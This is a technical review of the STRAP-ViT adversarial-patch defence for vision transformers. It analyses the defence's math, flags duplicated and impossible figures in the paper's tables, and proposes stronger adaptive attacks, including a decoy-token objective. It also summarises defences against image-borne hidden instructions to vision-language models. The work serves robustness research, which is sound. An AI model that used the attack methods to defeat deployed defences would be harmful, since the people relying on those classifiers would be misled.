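$$D(q\,\|\,m) = 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.6} + 2 \times 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 0.081.$$

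Half the sum is a JSD of about 0.086, and the score is about 0.29. The entropy form gives the same JSD, since $H(m)$ is 0.950 and the mean of $H(p)$ and $H(q)$ is 0.864.

### Threshold or top K

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe two ways to use the scores to select tokens, but the paper's text and algorithm differ on which one the defence uses. One selects every token whose score exceeds a threshold calibrated on clean images. The other selects the $K$ highest-scoring tokens, with $K$ between 2 and 8. In the abstract, they describe $K$ as the minimum number of tokens to transform, which suggests a combination of the two, but they treat it as the actual number when discussing settings.

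The choice matters most for images without a patch. The top-$K$ rule always transforms $K$ tokens, however ordinary they are, while a threshold can leave a clean image unchanged. But the threshold has to be very strict to do so often, because each image has 196 tokens and any of them could be wrongly flagged. If 1% of clean tokens are wrongly flagged, that is about two per image on average. If the errors were independent, 86% of clean images would have at least one flagged token, and reducing that share to 5% would require a threshold that wrongly flags only about one clean token in 3,800.

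A threshold adjusts to the size of the attack better than the top-$K$ rule, which requires the defender to decide in advance how large a patch to expect. A threshold can flag one token for a patch that fills a single image square and 16 for a large patch.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also describe the reference inconsistently. They compare a token with a clean reference for its position in one place and with the rest of its own image in another. A bird in an empty sky differs from the other tokens in its image, but it may be normal for its position if it is at the centre, where photographs often contain an object. A large patch would also distort a reference taken from the same image. Anyone reproducing the defence would have to settle both questions first.

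### The detector still sees only pixels

Chattopadhyay and colleagues present detection as working in a semantic space, where tokens carry meaning. The position of the detector in the model makes that hard to accept. Before the first block, no token has exchanged information with any other, and each is just

$$z_t = E\,x_t + e_t,$$

where $x_t$ holds the 768 pixel values of the image square, $E$ is the embedding matrix and $e_t$ is the position vector. A token at this stage contains nothing about the object in the picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined the main components of the learned embedding in ViT-L/32 and found that they looked like basis patterns for the fine structure within a square, so the embedding describes texture and colour.

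STRAP-ViT resembles the pixel detectors, although it operates inside the transformer. It measures a different statistic from Jedi's entropy, but both use only the local appearance of pixels. STRAP-ViT doesn't use the attention that a patch attracts or the patch's effect on the class token, which arise later in the model.

The formulas also show which pixel changes the score responds to, although the following derivation isn't in the paper. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between a token and one that would produce exactly the reference distribution. When $\Delta$ is small, expanding the logarithms gives

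$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_t,q_t) \approx \tfrac18\,\mathrm{Var}_{q_t}(\Delta),$$

where the variance runs over the channels and weights each by its reference probability. If the reference is close to the average clean token, the position vector cancels and $\Delta$ is roughly $E(x_t - \bar x_t)$, with $\bar x_t$ the average clean square at that position. Doubling a square's departure from the average then doubles its score. Strong contrast should make an innocent square look suspicious, much as busy foliage does for Jedi.

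For larger differences, the exponential makes the score rise more when a channel increases than when it decreases by the same amount. If the reference gives all 768 channels equal probability, raising one channel of the token by 3 produces a score of 0.082, but lowering it by 3 produces only 0.019. However far the channel falls, the score never exceeds about 0.021, because the channel's probability starts tiny and can't go below zero. But the next step in the model, layer normalisation, treats a channel well below the token's mean as just as large a signal as one equally far above it.

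An attacker might be able to exploit this. The embedding is linear, so a square that departs from the average in the opposite direction, like a photographic negative, reverses the sign of every entry in $\Delta$. Real patches raise some channels and lower others, hundreds at once, so reversing the signs may gain the attacker little. It would take an experiment to find out whether a patch can do most of its damage through the channels it lowers.

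### Three transformations in random combinations

Mitigation uses three operations on a selected token $z$. The norm projection limits the token's size. It moves any token outside a ball of radius $r$ to the nearest point on the ball and leaves the others alone. If the defender measures size by the ordinary Euclidean length, this is

$$T^{(1)}(z) = z \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{r}{\lVert z\rVert_2}\right).$$

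The projection can also use other norms, which can change the token's direction as well as its length. With the maximum norm, for example, it clips every entry to the range from $-r$ to $r$.

The affine map multiplies the token by a matrix and adds a vector:

$$T^{(2)}(z) = Az + b, \qquad \lVert A\rVert_2 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The condition on $A$ makes the map a contraction. If $u$ is the token with the patch and $v$ is the token the clean image would have produced, the distance between them after the map is at most $\gamma$ times the original distance. The shift $b$ doesn't affect this distance because it is added to both tokens.

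The last operation is another softmax, this time with a temperature $T$:

$$T^{(3)}(z) = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T), \qquad T > 0.$$

Here the softmax output replaces the token, whereas in detection the softmax only produces a score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues intend this to dampen spikes and change the balance between channels.

For each selected token, the defence draws a random subset of these operations and applies them in random order. There are three subsets with one operation, three with two operations and two possible orders each, and one with all three operations and six possible orders:

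$$3\times 1 + 3\times 2 + 1\times 6 = 15.$$

With four selected tokens, that makes $15^4 = 50{,}625$ combinations. The defender can also draw $r$, $p$ (here the choice of norm), $\gamma$, $A$, $b$ and $T$ at random, so the number of outcomes has no limit. An attacker using expectation over transformation only needs to sample the outcomes, not list them all.

The softmax appears in four of the seven subsets. A selected token goes through it 57% of the time if every subset is equally likely, and 73% of the time if every one of the 15 compositions is equally likely. The difference matters because the softmax changes a token's length far more than the other transformations do. For example, a token whose 768 entries follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a length of about 28, which a softmax at $T=1$ reduces to about 0.06.

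The order of the softmax and the affine map matters for the same reason. If the affine map comes after the softmax, $Az$ has a length below 1, so a shift $b$ of ordinary size is much larger than $Az$ and the token ends up close to $b$. If the affine map comes first, the softmax acts on a token that still contains a contracted copy of the patch.

### Computational cost

Detection takes a number of operations proportional to $Nd$, where $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is their width. For ViT-B/16, $Nd$ is 196 × 768, or about 150,000 entries. Even at 20 operations per entry, the total is about 3 million. A forward pass uses most of the model's 86 million weights once per token, or roughly 17 billion multiplications. Detection therefore adds about 0.02%. The defender must also store a reference for each position, which takes about 150,000 numbers in total.

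Chattopadhyay and colleagues say each transformation takes on the order of $d$ operations per token. For the affine map, this is true only if $A$ has a simple structure, such as a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each channel by its own factor. A full 768 by 768 matrix needs about 590,000 multiplications per token, which is still negligible for eight tokens, so the claim that the transformations need little computation holds either way. But a diagonal matrix can't mix channels, which limits how thoroughly the map can scramble a token.

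### What layer normalisation undoes

The first thing that happens to a transformed token is layer normalisation. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, defined it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a single vector's entries:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = g \odot \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $g$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift for each channel. They pointed out that rescaling an individual input has no effect on the result, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change by the same factor. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, worked out exactly which inputs end up at the same point. If one vector is a positive multiple of another plus the same constant in every channel, layer normalisation makes them identical.

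ViT normalises each token before the first attention layer, so a STRAP-ViT transformation that only rescales a token leaves its query, key and value in that layer unchanged. The Euclidean norm projection only rescales the token, as does an affine map that multiplies all channels equally and adds nothing. The patch therefore attracts the same attention in the first block and passes the same content to the class token. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't discuss this interaction.

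If all seven subsets are equally likely, on average one in seven selected tokens receives only the norm projection. If subsets are drawn independently for four selected tokens, there is a 46% chance that at least one token receives only that projection.

Less obviously, a softmax at high temperature is also close to a pure rescaling. When the entries of $z/T$ are small,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z/T) \approx \frac1d + \frac{z-\mu}{dT},$$

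which is a constant plus a positive multiple of the original token, the very case that Brody and colleagues describe. The table shows what happens to the token $(4, 1, -2)$, leaving out the learned scale and shift.

| Operation | Token afterwards | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1, −2) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) |
| Halving | (2, 0.5, −1) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) |
| Softmax, T = 10 | (0.44, 0.32, 0.24) | (1.28, −0.12, −1.16) |
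| Softmax, T = 1 | (0.95, 0.05, 0.00) | (1.41, −0.66, −0.76) |

At $T=10$, the softmax makes the three entries almost equal, but normalisation restores nearly the original pattern. At $T=1$, the largest channel stands out more after normalisation than it did originally. A high temperature therefore leaves the spikes almost unchanged, while a low one exaggerates them instead of tempering them. For a long token with normally distributed entries of standard deviation 1, the correlation between the original token and its softmax output is about 0.76 at $T=1$, 0.94 at $T=2$ and 0.998 at $T=10$.

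A diagonal affine map also preserves much of the pattern. If its factors are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and $\gamma$, and $b$ is zero, the token keeps a correlation of about 0.87 with its original, whatever the value of $\gamma$. A large $b$, factors with random signs or a full random matrix would change the token far more. The strength of the mitigation in the first block therefore depends on choices that the general formulas leave to the designer.

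There is one exception in practice, because software adds a small constant, commonly $10^{-6}$ in ViT implementations, to the variance before dividing, so that a token with equal entries doesn't cause a division by zero. The constant is negligible for a token of normal size, but the entries of a softmax over 768 channels are tiny. At $T=10$, the variance in the example above is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, so the constant dominates and the normalised token is about 13% of its usual size, before the learned scale and shift. At $T=1$, it is about 86%. This doesn't change the token's direction, but it weakens its influence on attention logits and values.

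### The smaller token in the residual stream

Rescaling does matter after the first attention step, because the residual connection bypasses layer normalisation and carries the transformed token forward at its reduced size. Suppose a token has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 5. Without the defence, the original token is twice as long as the added vector. If the defence first shrinks the token to length 1, the added vector is five times as long as the token. Later normalisation can't restore the original proportions because it rescales the whole sum.

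A softmax that cuts the length of a token's vector from 28 to 0.06 leaves almost none of the token's own content in the residual stream, so after the first attention layer the vector consists mainly of that layer's output. The transformation therefore works much like deleting the token after the first attention layer instead of before it, and the patch's content can still reach other tokens in that one layer.

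That chance may not help the patch much. An ordinary patch can normally act in all 12 layers, but Liu and colleagues found that the patches they studied typically drew attention in the middle ones. By then, a shrunken token has lost most of its original content. A patch that captures attention in the first layer, however, would avoid the strongest effects of the mitigation. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised their DETR patches for that layer, though in a different kind of model and without a defence in place.

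If near-deletion explains most of the benefit, the random choice of transformations may contribute very little. One could test this by replacing the selected tokens with zeros, or with the average clean token for their position, and comparing the accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't report such a test.

### How much of the patch a few tokens cover

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that they choose $K$ so that the transformed tokens cover at least 50% of the patch, but this is impossible at the lower settings. Each token in ViT-B/16 covers 256 pixels, and a 40 by 40 patch has 1,600. Two tokens can therefore cover at most 512 pixels, or 32% of the patch, and four can cover at most 1,024, or 64%.

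The table gives the best case for each single-patch size tested, assuming that the detector makes no mistakes and that the patch sits where the selected squares cover as much of it as possible.

| Side of patch (pixels) | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32% | 64% | 96% |
| 45 | 25% | 51% | 92% |
| 50 | 20% | 41% | 82% |

So two tokens can't cover half of any of these patches, and four, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe as the average setting, can't cover half of the largest. Poor alignment with the token grid lowers coverage further in some cases. A 40-pixel patch that starts four pixels into a token along both axes fills only one token completely, and the four tokens that overlap it most cover 52% of it. At the worst alignment, four tokens cover 47% of a 45-pixel patch.

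Coverage is lower still for the other model they tested, which uses *DINOv2* (2023), a family of vision transformers trained without labels. These models cut the image into 14-by-14-pixel squares, so each token covers only 196 pixels. Four tokens can cover at most 784 of the 1,600 pixels in a 40-by-40-pixel patch, or 49%.

When an image contains several patches, the $K$ selected tokens have to cover all of them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used four tokens against two patches of 40 pixels or three of 35, and eight tokens against four patches of 30 pixels or five of 25. By the same calculation for ViT-B/16, the best possible coverage is 32% and 28% with four tokens, and 53% and 55% with eight. They raised $K$ to suit the number of patches, which a defender who doesn't know that number can't do.

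The defence may work despite low coverage. A patch optimised against the undefended model depends on all its tokens working together, so disabling a third of them may be enough to break it. But the remaining tokens could in principle still fool the model. If the defence transforms two of the four squares that a grid-aligned 40-pixel patch fills, the attacker still controls the other two and parts of five more. Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on nearly every image by optimising patches for just two complete squares.

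## STRAP-ViT: reported results and its own adaptive test

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested STRAP-ViT on ViT-B/16 and on a DINOv2 model with a fine-tuned classifier. They used ImageNet and Caltech-101, a smaller collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. They used Brown's patch, LaVAN and GDPA to make single patches with sides of 40, 45 or 50 pixels. For ViT-B/16 only, they also used RP2 to put two to five smaller patches on each image.

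### Accuracy against fixed patches

The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. It leaves out the results for RP2 with two, three and four patches because they duplicate others in the preprint.

| Attack | Side of patch (pixels) | ViT-B/16, no defence | ViT-B/16, STRAP-ViT | DINOv2, no defence | DINOv2, STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.5 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Brown | 40 | 3.6 | 78.8 | 7.2 | 83.9 |
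| Brown | 45 | 2.9 | 77.9 | 7.5 | 83.2 |
| Brown | 50 | 1.2 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 83.8 |
| LaVAN | 40 | 7.4 | 79.2 | 13.0 | 83.2 |
| LaVAN | 45 | 2.1 | 78.4 | 6.0 | 83.6 |
| LaVAN | 50 | 0.3 | 78.5 | 4.1 | 82.2 |
| GDPA | 40 | 31.9 | 77.2 | 37.6 | 81.0 |
| GDPA | 45 | 24.6 | 76.8 | 28.3 | 82.2 |
| GDPA | 50 | 12.9 | 76.1 | 18.7 | 80.6 |
| RP2, five patches | 25 | 3.1 | 73.4 | – | – |

On ViT-B/16, STRAP-ViT restores nearly all the accuracy lost to patches and lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points. Brown's 40-pixel patch cuts accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%, and the defence brings it back to 78.8%. On Caltech-101, the defence lowers accuracy on clean images more, from 90.4% to 88.6%. Single patches there reduce accuracy to between 1.3% and 28.1% without the defence, compared with 87.5% to 89.4% with it.

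The patches were strong, so a weak attack doesn't explain the recovery. Brown's patch left an undefended ViT-B/16 with 3.6% accuracy in the STRAP-ViT tests, compared with 36.7% when the same group tested ODDR.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report in the abstract that robust accuracy is within 2–3% of the clean baseline. Their ImageNet results for Brown's patch and LaVAN match this, with ViT-B/16 1.3 to 2.6 points below its baseline. But the gap is 3.3 to 4.4 points for GDPA and 7.1 points for five RP2 patches, and it reaches 5.4 points for DINOv2 on Caltech-101.

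Enlarging the patch from 40 to 50 pixels increases its area by 56% but lowers the defended ViT-B/16's accuracy by only about a point or less. Four tokens can cover at most 64% of the smaller patch and 41% of the larger one. This suggests that disabling part of a patch is enough when the attacker hasn't trained it to work with some of its tokens missing.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report no detection rate, so we don't know how often the selected tokens lay on the patch. They also list a single clean accuracy, 80.1%, above the results for both $K=4$ and $K=8$, although they expect a higher $K$ to damage clean images more. We therefore don't know how much the setting they needed against four or five patches reduces accuracy on clean images.

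### Problems in the tables

Twenty-four accuracy figures appear twice in the preprint, under different attacks. The rows for two, three and four RP2 patches match the rows for a single GDPA patch of 40, 45 and 50 pixels to the last decimal. The match covers both datasets, with and without the defence, and both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. (Top-5 counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring.)

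Two different attacks would not agree this closely by chance, so at least one set of figures doesn't belong to the attack it is listed under. The preprint doesn't show which. That leaves only the row for five patches as evidence about multiple patches, so readers can't tell how accuracy changes as patches are added. The GDPA results for ViT-B/16 are also in doubt. The problem doesn't affect the results for Brown's patch, for LaVAN, or for any of the three single-patch attacks on DINOv2.

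The table gives one impossible top-5 accuracy, 100.3%, for DINOv2 with the defence on ImageNet under a 45-pixel Brown patch. The reported gain of 81.8 points over an undefended 18.5% adds up to the same total. The top-1 accuracy in that row, 83.2%, is plausible, and the main claims don't depend on top-5 accuracy, but the error is a reason to wait for corrected tables before relying on small differences.

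Some of the other figures are possible but odd. STRAP-ViT raises the clean accuracy of DINOv2 on ImageNet from 83.8% to 86.0%, although its transformations can only remove information from a token. In six of the 18 single-patch settings on Caltech-101, the defended model is more accurate on patched images than on clean ones, by up to 0.8 points. Chance could account for this if the test sets were small. At an accuracy of 78%, the standard error is 1.9 points with 500 images and 0.2 points with 50,000. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't say how many images they used, so gaps of a point or two between rows are best ignored.

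The comparison with rival defences needs the most caution. Apart from certified defences, which need a separate comparison, Chattopadhyay and colleagues list four robust accuracies for "the ViT model" on ImageNet against a 40-pixel Brown patch: 62.6% for DefensiveDR, 70.6% for Jedi, 74.3% for ODDR and 78.8% for STRAP-ViT. But their earlier ODDR paper gave the same figures for DefensiveDR and Jedi on Swin V2-B, a different transformer with a clean accuracy of 84.5%. In that paper, ODDR scored 81.9% on Swin V2-B and 83.1% on ViT-B/16, both well above the 74.3% in the later table.

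The older ODDR scores don't prove that ODDR is better, because they come from a weaker attack and a model with higher clean accuracy. Relative to each model's baseline, ODDR lost 2.7 points on ViT-B/16 and STRAP-ViT lost 1.7. A fair ranking would need results for both defences on the same model, patches and images, which the published figures don't provide.

### The adaptive attack

Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider an attacker who knows everything about STRAP-ViT. They argue that such an attacker has to make a patch that doesn't stand out and still works after the transformations.

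For the first requirement, they compute the score of every token in the clean image and take the highest. They then constrain the optimisation so that the patch never exceeds it. Applied token by token, the constraint is

$$\max_{t \in P} s_t(x_p) \;\le\; \max_{t} s_t(x),$$

where $P$ is the set of tokens the patch touches, $x$ is the clean image and $x_p$ is the patched one. For the second requirement, they train the patch through all three kinds of transformation, following the expectation-over-transformation method of Athalye and colleagues.

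STRAP-ViT reports that the resulting patches lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline, and that the transformations greatly weakened them. It doesn't name the model or the dataset, and "15%" could mean percentage points or a proportion of the baseline. The table gives the accuracy that would remain under each reading.

| Model and dataset | Clean baseline | After a fall of 15 points | After a fall of 15% of the baseline |
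|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80.5% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| ViT-B/16, Caltech-101 | 90.4% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 83.8% | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2, Caltech-101 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 80.8% |

It is also unclear whether the defence was switched on during the adaptive test. If it was, and the model was ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the adaptive patch reduced accuracy to 65.5% or 68.4%, which is 10 to 13 points below the 78.8% reported against Brown's fixed patch. The defence would still be useful, but accuracy would stay within the claimed 2–3% of the baseline only against attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

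The 15% could instead describe the constrained patch on an undefended model, with the transformations reducing the damage further, as in the ODDR test. The paper would then give no figure for the defended model under adaptive attack. The patch would also be a weak attack, since it lowers the accuracy of an undefended ViT-B/16 by only 15 points, compared with 77 for Brown's patch.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the attack in two paragraphs, without a table. They don't report the patch size, the number of optimisation steps, how many transformations were sampled at each step, how many times the attack restarted from a new random patch, how it enforced the constraint, or which value of $K$ the defence used. Readers would need these details to judge the attack's strength.

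### The constraint doesn't match the selection rule

Even a strong optimiser would be hampered by this constraint, because staying below the highest clean score isn't what an attacker needs.

Suppose the defence transforms the four highest-scoring tokens, and the top scores in the clean image are 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26. A patch covers nine other squares, and its tokens each score 0.29. The patch satisfies the constraint, but the defence still selects three of its tokens, along with the token at 0.30. To avoid selection altogether, all nine patch tokens would have to score below 0.26.

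If the defence uses a threshold instead, the constraint can be far too strict. In a photograph of clear sky, every clean token may score well below the threshold, so the constraint rules out patches that the detector would not have flagged. The test therefore weakens the attack without reliably hiding the patch from the detector.

An attack can also perform poorly because its optimiser fails to balance its objectives. This happened when Lovisotto and colleagues added an attention loss without rescaling it, and a JSD penalty could weaken an attack in the same way. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Jain (2024) traces weak attacks on these models to gradient masking, where the gradient gives the attacker little useful guidance even though harmful inputs exist. "Limited success" could therefore reflect either a robust defence or a poorly optimised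 attack.

### The case for robustness

The argument behind the test is sound but limited. The two requirements conflict because a patch has to move a token a long way to be effective, and doing so tends to raise the token's score.

Independent evidence supports this. Fu and colleagues found that a one-square attack on DeiT-S did far less damage when it could change each pixel only slightly. They limited the distance from the original pixels, while STRAP-ViT measures the distance from a typical clean token, but keeping either distance small will probably weaken a patch.

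Coverage may also be less of a weakness than it looks from the percentages. A 40-pixel patch fills at most four squares completely, and these are likely to score highest. If the defence transforms all four, the attacker keeps only the squares at the patch's edges, which also contain some of the ordinary image. Partial control of a token is less useful to the attacker than full control, though the off-grid patches optimised by Gu and colleagues show that it has some use.

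What remains open is how much these obstacles cost an attacker who optimises against the actual defence.

### A fuller test of a similar defence

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a test can look like for a different kind of model. Its defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), protects vision-language models, which answer questions about images, against pictures that carry hidden instructions. GTM scores each image token by its influence on the model's internal state and replaces the $k$ highest-scoring tokens with zeros. Like STRAP-ViT's top-$K$ rule, it alters a fixed number of the most suspicious tokens.

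STRAP-ViT reports three adaptive attacks. The first added a penalty on the scores of the selected tokens, and the result kept was the best from several penalty weights. The second ran the complete defence at every step, masked the tokens exactly as in use, and optimised what remained. The third replaced the hard choice of tokens with a smooth approximation, but made no progress in 10,000 steps. The table gives success rates for the first two, each run for 1,000 steps. The images carried faint changes over their whole area instead of a patch.

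| Attack | Pixels change by up to 32/256 | Pixels change by up to 64/256 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, no defence | 82.73% | 68.18% |
| Penalty on scores, against GTM | 4.55% | 26.36% |
| Defence inside the attack, against GTM | 19.09% | 31.82% |

At the smaller limit, attacks that included the defence succeeded four times as often as those that penalised the scores. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only the penalty, they would have reported a success rate under 5%. The score constraint in the STRAP-ViT test more closely resembles that weaker attack, though Chattopadhyay and colleagues combined it with training through the transformations.

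This test is also flawed. Without any defence, the attack succeeded less often when it was allowed to change pixels more. The best attack can't do worse with a larger limit, because it can always reuse the smaller change. Some of the optimisation must have stopped before finding the best attack, so the results with the defence are probably too favourable as well. Readers can see this only because the paper lists its settings and results in a table.

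GTM's results are also relevant to whether STRAP-ViT needs its randomness. Zeroing the selected tokens was enough on its own to reduce the success rate of fixed-position patches of 80 and 100 pixels from 97% or more without a defence to 0%. However, those patches weren't adaptive, and the models were different from STRAP-ViT's.

### Using up the K-token budget

An attacker can get past a rule that transforms a fixed number of tokens by causing it to select other tokens, without having to hide the patch.

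*Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, July 2026) presents an attack on defences that suppress the tokens with the most attention. It uses an existing patch to cause the wrong answer and a separate decoy, optimised to push other tokens up the attention ranking. On ImageNet, across several vision transformers and attacks, the decoys drew high attention scores away from the harmful region while the attack kept much of its effect. Because the decoy only has to redirect attention, the attacker does not need to balance misclassification against evasion in a single objective.

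Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attacked rankings based on attention, whereas STRAP-ViT ranks tokens by JSD. A JSD decoy should be easier to make because a token's score depends only on the pixels inside its own square, so the attacker can design the decoy without running any attention layers.

A 48-by-48-pixel patch aligned with the ViT-B/16 grid covers 4.6% of the image and fills nine squares. This favours the attacker, who can make $K$ of these squares as conspicuous as possible and use the rest to cause the error.

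| K | Decoy squares | Harmful squares left untransformed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |

Lovisotto and colleagues brought the accuracy of ViT-B close to zero with a single square, so even one may be enough. With five squares, the attacker has more than the four that fooled DeiT-small on every image in the matched comparison.

If $D$ is the set of $K$ decoy tokens and $H$ the set of harmful ones, the attacker can optimise

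$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(x_p, T)\big] - \lambda \max\!\Big(0,\; \max_{t\in H} s_t - \min_{t\in D} s_t + m\Big),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss, $T$ is a random draw of transformations for the selected tokens, and $m$ is a small safety margin. The penalty disappears as soon as every decoy outscores every harmful token by $m$. From then on, at least $K$ tokens rank above each harmful one, so a top-$K$ rule can't select any of them, whatever the rest of the image contains. The harmful squares don't have to look ordinary. They only have to look less extreme than squares built for no other purpose than to look extreme.

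An experiment could prove this prediction wrong. The decoys leave fewer pixels for the harmful squares, and once transformed, they add attention noise that the attacker can't fully predict. The single-square result also came from a patch optimised separately for each image on an undefended model, and a universal patch would need more room.

Decoys don't help against a threshold, because it doesn't limit how many tokens the defence can select. The attacker has to either keep each harmful token under the threshold or let the defence transform it and rely on the others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe both rules, so a convincing evaluation has to attack both.

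### What a convincing test would include

The attack should include the defence as it runs in practice. At every step it would score the tokens, select the suspicious ones, draw several random transformations, and follow the average gradient. All three transformations and the JSD score have usable gradients. Only the selection is discrete, and the attacker can hold it fixed while computing each gradient, then update it at the next step. A loss term on the scores, such as the decoy penalty, provides a gradient for changing the ranking.

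The objectives should include an attention-aware loss as well as cross-entropy, since none of the four attacks in the STRAP-ViT paper was designed for transformers. Attention to the patch matters most in the first block, because a transformed token can still pass on its content there before the residual stream loses most of it.

Tests should use both image-specific and universal patches, at several sizes and alignments. They should also fix $K$ before the attacker chooses a patch, which the RP2 test did not do.

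An attack with 1,000 steps and 20 random draws per step needs 20,000 forward and backward passes per image. On the T4 graphics processor that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used, that should take about five to ten minutes for ViT-B/16, so a small laboratory could run the attack on a few hundred images.

Some simple checks would show whether the attack is working. It should lower accuracy at least as much as Brown's fixed patch does. More steps, more random draws or a larger patch shouldn't make it weaker, and a patch that covers the entire image should bring accuracy to nearly zero. If the attack passed these checks and accuracy still stayed high, with several restarts and the worst result counted for each image, the case for STRAP-ViT would be much stronger.

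### Work since March 2026

As of October 2026, STRAP-ViT appears to have no independent replication, no public code and no published attack aimed at it. The paper has been out for only seven months, so their absence is little evidence for or against the defence.

Many efficient vision transformers save computation by dropping tokens that seem unimportant. A later paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026), surveys two attacks that target this mechanism to slow the model down instead of causing wrong predictions. SlowFormer uses one universal patch, for example 64 by 64 pixels, to make the model keep tokens it would have dropped. DeSparsify does the same with faint changes fitted to each image.

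Goyal and colleagues explain both attacks by the way these models choose tokens. If the choice depends on a smooth statistic of the image, the attacker can follow its gradient and change the pixels to steer the choice, just as an ordinary attack steers the predicted class. Their argument concerns models that save computation and doesn't mention STRAP-ViT. But it also applies to STRAP-ViT, which chooses tokens using the JSD, another smooth statistic of the image.

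All four STRAP-ViT researchers also worked on *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026), which defends against the DeSparsify attack by resizing each image by a random factor, applying a median filter and compressing it as a JPEG. On 500 ImageNet images with DeiT-Small, the attack cancelled 60.6% of the computational savings from dropping tokens, and the defence reduced this to 7.5%. Clean accuracy fell by 7 points, from 83.5% to 76.5%, far more than the 0.4 points reported for STRAP-ViT on ViT-B/16.

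They discuss an adaptive attack but don't run one. They expect randomness to make the attack need more computation, because the attacker has to average over many draws, and they expect the rounding in JPEG compression to block the gradient. STRAP-ViT's transformations contain no such rounding, so its defence depends on its randomness and the detector. Goyal and colleagues leave tests of MOAT against patches to future work.

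## Patch detectors tested by independent adaptive attackers

The only published adaptive attack on STRAP-ViT comes from its developers, Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Outside researchers have attacked several other patch detectors, some of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests.

### Local gradients smoothing and digital watermarking

Neighbouring pixels in a patch tend to differ sharply. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, built a defence (LGS) on this. They measure how fast the pixel values change at each point and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1 across the image, which gives a map $g(x)$. They then set the map to zero in every 15 by 15 pixel window where its average is 0.1 or less. Whatever remains darkens the image:

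$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \lambda\, g(x)),$$

with $\lambda g(x)$ capped at 1. At $\lambda = 2.3$, their strongest setting, a pixel with $g = 0.2$ keeps 54% of its value, and any pixel with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black. On Inception v3, a convolutional network, LaVAN patches covering 2% of the image cut accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS brought it back to 70.9%.

Digital watermarking (DW), which Hayes proposed in 2018, uses the gradient of the classification loss instead. Pixels that strongly influence the loss tend to cluster on a patch, so DW masks dense clusters of them. On a clean image, though, the cluster usually lies on the object. When Naseer and colleagues ran DW on ImageNet, it scored 52.8% on clean images and 67.7% on images with a small patch, presumably because the mask then fell on the patch instead of the object.

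Naseer and colleagues also tried to break LGS with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique for attacking defences that contain a step without a useful gradient. The attacker runs the defence as normal, but computes the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged. The attack succeeded on 18% of 1,000 images with LGS, compared with 88% without a defence. They concluded that LGS was by far the most resistant of the defences they compared.

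But BPDA throws away information that the attacker needs here. For pixels below the cap, the true derivative of output pixel $i$ with respect to input pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial x_j} = (1-\lambda g_i)\,\delta_{ij} \;-\; \lambda x_i \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_j},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. BPDA replaces all of this with $\delta_{ij}$. It therefore loses the term in $\partial g_i/\partial x_j$, which tells the attacker how to change neighbouring pixels so that LGS darkens the patch less.

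Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, included the smoothing step in the gradient calculation. The windows and the threshold still had no gradient, but the smoothing step alone provided enough gradient for the attack. Against DW, BPDA was enough. Their attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, and any wrong class counted as a success. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet.

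| Defence | Attack takes the defence into account | 42-pixel patch | 52-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| DW | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| DW | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Attacks that ignored the defences roughly reproduced the published scores, so Chiang and colleagues had not simply set the defences up badly. The LGS developers had tested it against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error and may explain some of the difference. Even so, LGS had passed an adaptive test that used a respected method, and it failed against an attack that used a better gradient.

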